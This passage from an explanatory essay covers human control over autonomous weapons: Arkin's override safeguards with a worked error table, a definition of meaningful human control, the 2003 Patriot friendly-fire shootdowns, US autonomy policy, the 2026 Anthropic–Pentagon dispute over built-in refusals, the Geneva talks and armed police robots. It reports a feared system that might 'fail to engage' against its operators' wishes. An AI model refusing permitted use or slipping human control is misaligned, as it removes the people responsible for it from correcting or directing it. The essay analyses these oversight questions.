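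The cemetery was an easy case because a map can show where it is. Like the proofs about unmanned aircraft in an earlier section, the governor depends on the evidence it is given. If the sensors misidentify a wedding as an enemy platoon, it will approve the attack. The fifth step also requires a moral decision, because someone has to specify how many civilian deaths are acceptable for a given target, and the robot will apply that number consistently even if it is a bad one.

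### Ordering it not to fire, and ordering it to fire

Arkin's operator could override the governor by forbidding an attack it had permitted or ordering one it had blocked. Forbidding an attack worked like an emergency stop, and Arkin didn't require the operator to justify it.

For the second, he proposed several safeguards. The robot should explain which constraint the attack would violate. The operator should then explicitly accept responsibility, and a second person should confirm the order, as in a two-key procedure. The system should also record the order and its justification so that higher authorities can review it.

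To illustrate the effect of the second key, suppose a robot proposes 1,000 attacks, 900 lawful and 100 unlawful. The governor permits 95% of the lawful attacks and 10% of the unlawful ones. An operator then reviews the refusals and judges each one correctly 80% of the time.

| | Lawful | Unlawful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks the governor permits | 855 | 10 |
| Attacks it refuses | 45 | 90 |
| Refused attacks the operator orders anyway | 36 | 18 |
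| Those that an equally skilled second person also approves | about 29 | about 4 |

The operator is right four times in five, but a third of the attacks he orders over the governor's refusal are unlawful, because most of the attacks the governor refuses should be refused. Letting him override the governor raises the total number of unlawful attacks from 10 to 28. Requiring the second key reduces the total to about 14, but only if the second person judges independently.

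If the same operator reviewed the permitted attacks instead, he would stop 8 of the 10 unlawful ones and 171 lawful ones. The rate of wrongful overrides is high, but an army can often attack a parked tank later, while nobody can undo an unlawful killing. This is the main reason stopping the robot should be easier than making it fire.

The asymmetry is much weaker in defence. If a ship's gun is about to shoot down a missile and a confused officer orders it to hold fire, the crew may die. A wrong refusal by the governor would be just as deadly, and there would be no time to find a second key. The people in charge of such a gun need to set its rules in advance and keep it away from civilian air traffic.

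When the target is a person and there is time, it would be safer not to offer the second order at all. A commander who is sure the robot is wrong could still order the attack by other means and answer for it as usual.

### Meaningful human control

Many governments and campaigners say that people must keep "meaningful human control" over weapons, but they often don't define the phrase. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a definition with two conditions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018).

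The first, which they called tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If a commander would hold fire when an enemy surrenders, a weapon under his control must do the same, so it must be able to recognise surrender.

The second condition, tracing, is that the system's actions can be traced to at least one person who was involved in its design or use, understood what it could do, and knew that others could rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

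A weapon with a veto button can fail both the tracking and tracing conditions. Suppose it identifies armed men by their outline and gives its operator ten seconds to object. One man drops his rifle and raises his hands. The weapon has no category for surrender, and the operator sees only a red square marked "hostile", so he doesn't object. The man's surrender should have stopped the attack but had no effect on it, so tracking fails. Tracing to the operator also fails if nobody had told him that the weapon couldn't recognise surrender. Tracing might succeed with an engineer or a general who knew this and deployed the weapon anyway.

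A system can also meet both conditions without a human approving each shot. A naval gun that fires only at fast objects over an empty stretch of sea may do what the ship's captain would want, and the captain may understand its limits well. The definition therefore supports those who say that humans can exercise control beforehand, but they must still show that the weapon responds to the right reasons.

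The tracking condition doesn't settle whose reasons are relevant. A cruel commander's weapon could track his wishes perfectly, so the standard has to include reasons he ought to have, such as those in the laws of war. Both conditions also come in degrees, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set no threshold for passing or failing a weapon. Their definition does answer Sparrow's objection, because armies that followed it would not deploy a weapon if no suitable person could answer for it.

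### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The American Patriot system tracks incoming missiles and aircraft, classifies them and can fire with or without a person's approval. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. They hit a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members, and later a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

A British board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The classification criteria were very broad and had not been adapted to the actual threat from Iraq. The Tornado's identification transponder, which should have marked it as friendly, was probably not working. The battery's own communications equipment had not arrived, so its crew had a limited picture of the airspace.

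The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. They were fully trained, but their training had focused on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. The crew couldn't know that, and if the track had been a real missile, waiting might have killed them.

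The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, examined the Patriot's performance in the war and published a summary in 2005. It found that the system operated largely automatically and that operators were trained to trust the software. That approach might suit a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties near some 60 batteries. The board estimated that batteries had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft. If there were two million and the system misjudged one in a million, it would endanger two friendly aircraft.

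The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement, with changes to the software, displays and training to support it. Those changes are essential. In the Tornado case, a person authorised the use of force, so a rule requiring authorisation would not have saved the crew. Narrower classification criteria or a working link to people who knew where the Tornado was might have saved them.

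The crew of the Vincennes misread correct data from their machine, and the people who fired on the Tornado believed a machine that was wrong. In both cases, those who fired lacked an independent check that they trusted. Neither case shows that people or machines are generally safer.

### US rules in December 2026

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. The department issued it in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack.

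Under the directive, if a weapon can't complete an engagement as its operators intended, it must end the engagement or seek further human input. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before deployment. Exceptions include some supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles against sudden attacks but don't select people as targets.

President Trump ordered a revision of the directive in a memorandum of 5 June 2026. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had 90 days to update it and must then review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is still the public rule.

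NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes targeting doctrine, approved in April, that envisages a move from humans initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In the terms used above, this is a move from in the loop to on the loop. The doctrine also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both accounts can be true, since the doctrine concerns the future and the official was describing current practice.

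The definitions also leave a gap. If software picks a target, an officer clicks "approve" and an ordinary missile hits the target, the missile isn't autonomous, but the software may have made the decision that mattered. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* therefore proposes treating the targeting software as a weapon system too. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, would update the existing definitions without replacing them.

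Written policy also works only if people follow it. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a US Government Accountability Office review of ten military AI projects, some of them weapons. Officials on three of the ten didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to show how common this is, and some were at an early stage. But *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to have the new command operating by October 2027, so it will need more people who can monitor such systems.

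### A supplier's refusal

In 2026, the US government and the AI company Anthropic disputed who may limit a military system's use. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic's model, Claude, to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to its court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. In March, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic sued.

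In August a federal judge in California struck down one of the two designations as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The dissenting judge thought Congress had written the law to address threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the government opposed it in November. The court had not yet decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant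 the request.

The majority's fear would also lead an army to want a way around Arkin's governor. A refusal built into a weapon may prevent a crime or leave soldiers undefended. But Arkin's constraints came from the laws of war and the army's own rules, while Anthropic's came from a private supplier and could exclude uses that the government considers lawful. The government can argue that elected leaders and military commanders should set such limits. A supplier can reply that it knows what its product can't do and should be free to decline a contract. That reply doesn't settle whether the government may penalise the supplier for declining.

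The June memorandum requires contracts to ensure that no company can prevent the use of a national security AI system, disable it or materially change it, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI*. This protects soldiers from a supplier who switches off their equipment in battle. It also means that a manufacturer that discovers a dangerous fault cannot shut down the units itself and must rely on the military to act on its warning.

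### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. At its seventh review conference, which ended on 21 November 2026, the parties agreed that a group of governmental experts should draft an instrument within two years and recommend whether it should be legally binding, as News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. They did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty.

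About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had formally proposed negotiations, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Supporters argue that technology is moving faster than diplomacy and that states can't rely on each other's voluntary restraint. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to prohibit weapons whose effects are unpredictable and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. Ukraine, which is using drones in a war, supported or was open to a protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

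The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the demand for binding rules. In earlier talks, states in this group argued that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons, and the US added that autonomy could make attacks more precise and spare civilians. Supporters of a treaty also accept that existing law applies, but the two sides disagree about whether it covers the human role adequately.

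China has taken a third position. In a 2022 working paper, it called for a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but a weapon had to have all of several features to count as unacceptable, one of which was that nobody could terminate it once it had started. A weapon with a working stop button would therefore fall outside the ban, even if its operator had no realistic chance of using it.

The convention works by consensus among 128 parties, so any one of them can block a decision. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that some formal sessions were cancelled because of Russian procedural objections, and that some observers want states to prepare for negotiations outside the convention. States that want stricter rules could then agree on them among themselves, as happened with the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. But Russia and the United States never joined that treaty, and a similar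 one on autonomous weapons might not bind the largest producers of those weapons.

### Armed police robots

Police usually operate a robot from nearby, and a siege may last for hours. In July 2016, a man who had shot five police officers dead in Dallas took refuge in a college building. After long negotiations failed, officers killed him, with the police chief's approval, using explosives carried in by a bomb-disposal robot. An officer controlled the robot throughout, so it made no decisions that anyone needed to override, and it was the police's decision to use force that needed checking.

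A robot can weaken the usual justification for killing a suspect, which is that officers or bystanders are in immediate danger. If the suspect is alone in a room, officers behind a wall may be able to wait, or they could use the robot to deliver a telephone or gas. In Dallas, the police feared that the man would kill again and believed that other approaches would expose officers to fire. Arkin's point that a robot can be put at risk is a reason to send one in, but also a reason not to arm it.

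San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted in November 2022 to let the police use robots to deliver lethal force in extreme cases, but reversed the decision a week later after protests. Only a few of the most senior officers could have authorised such force, after using or evaluating alternatives. Requiring their approval made sense because a siege leaves time to telephone a chief. It would add little if the chief knew only what the officers at the scene had told her, so she should also see the robot's camera feed and hear from the negotiator.

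An opinion article in Observer argues that police and security robots around the world observe while humans decide. It mentions a robotic dog that police in Nottinghamshire are testing for armed sieges. The dog enters first to assess the scene, and officers make every decision about force. This is a good use of a robot because it gives officers information and time. But the principle that humans decide would also have permitted the killing in Dallas. A police force that arms a robot therefore needs rules for when its officers may fire as well as for what the robot may do. A senior officer who authorises lethal force should have to record why the police could not wait.
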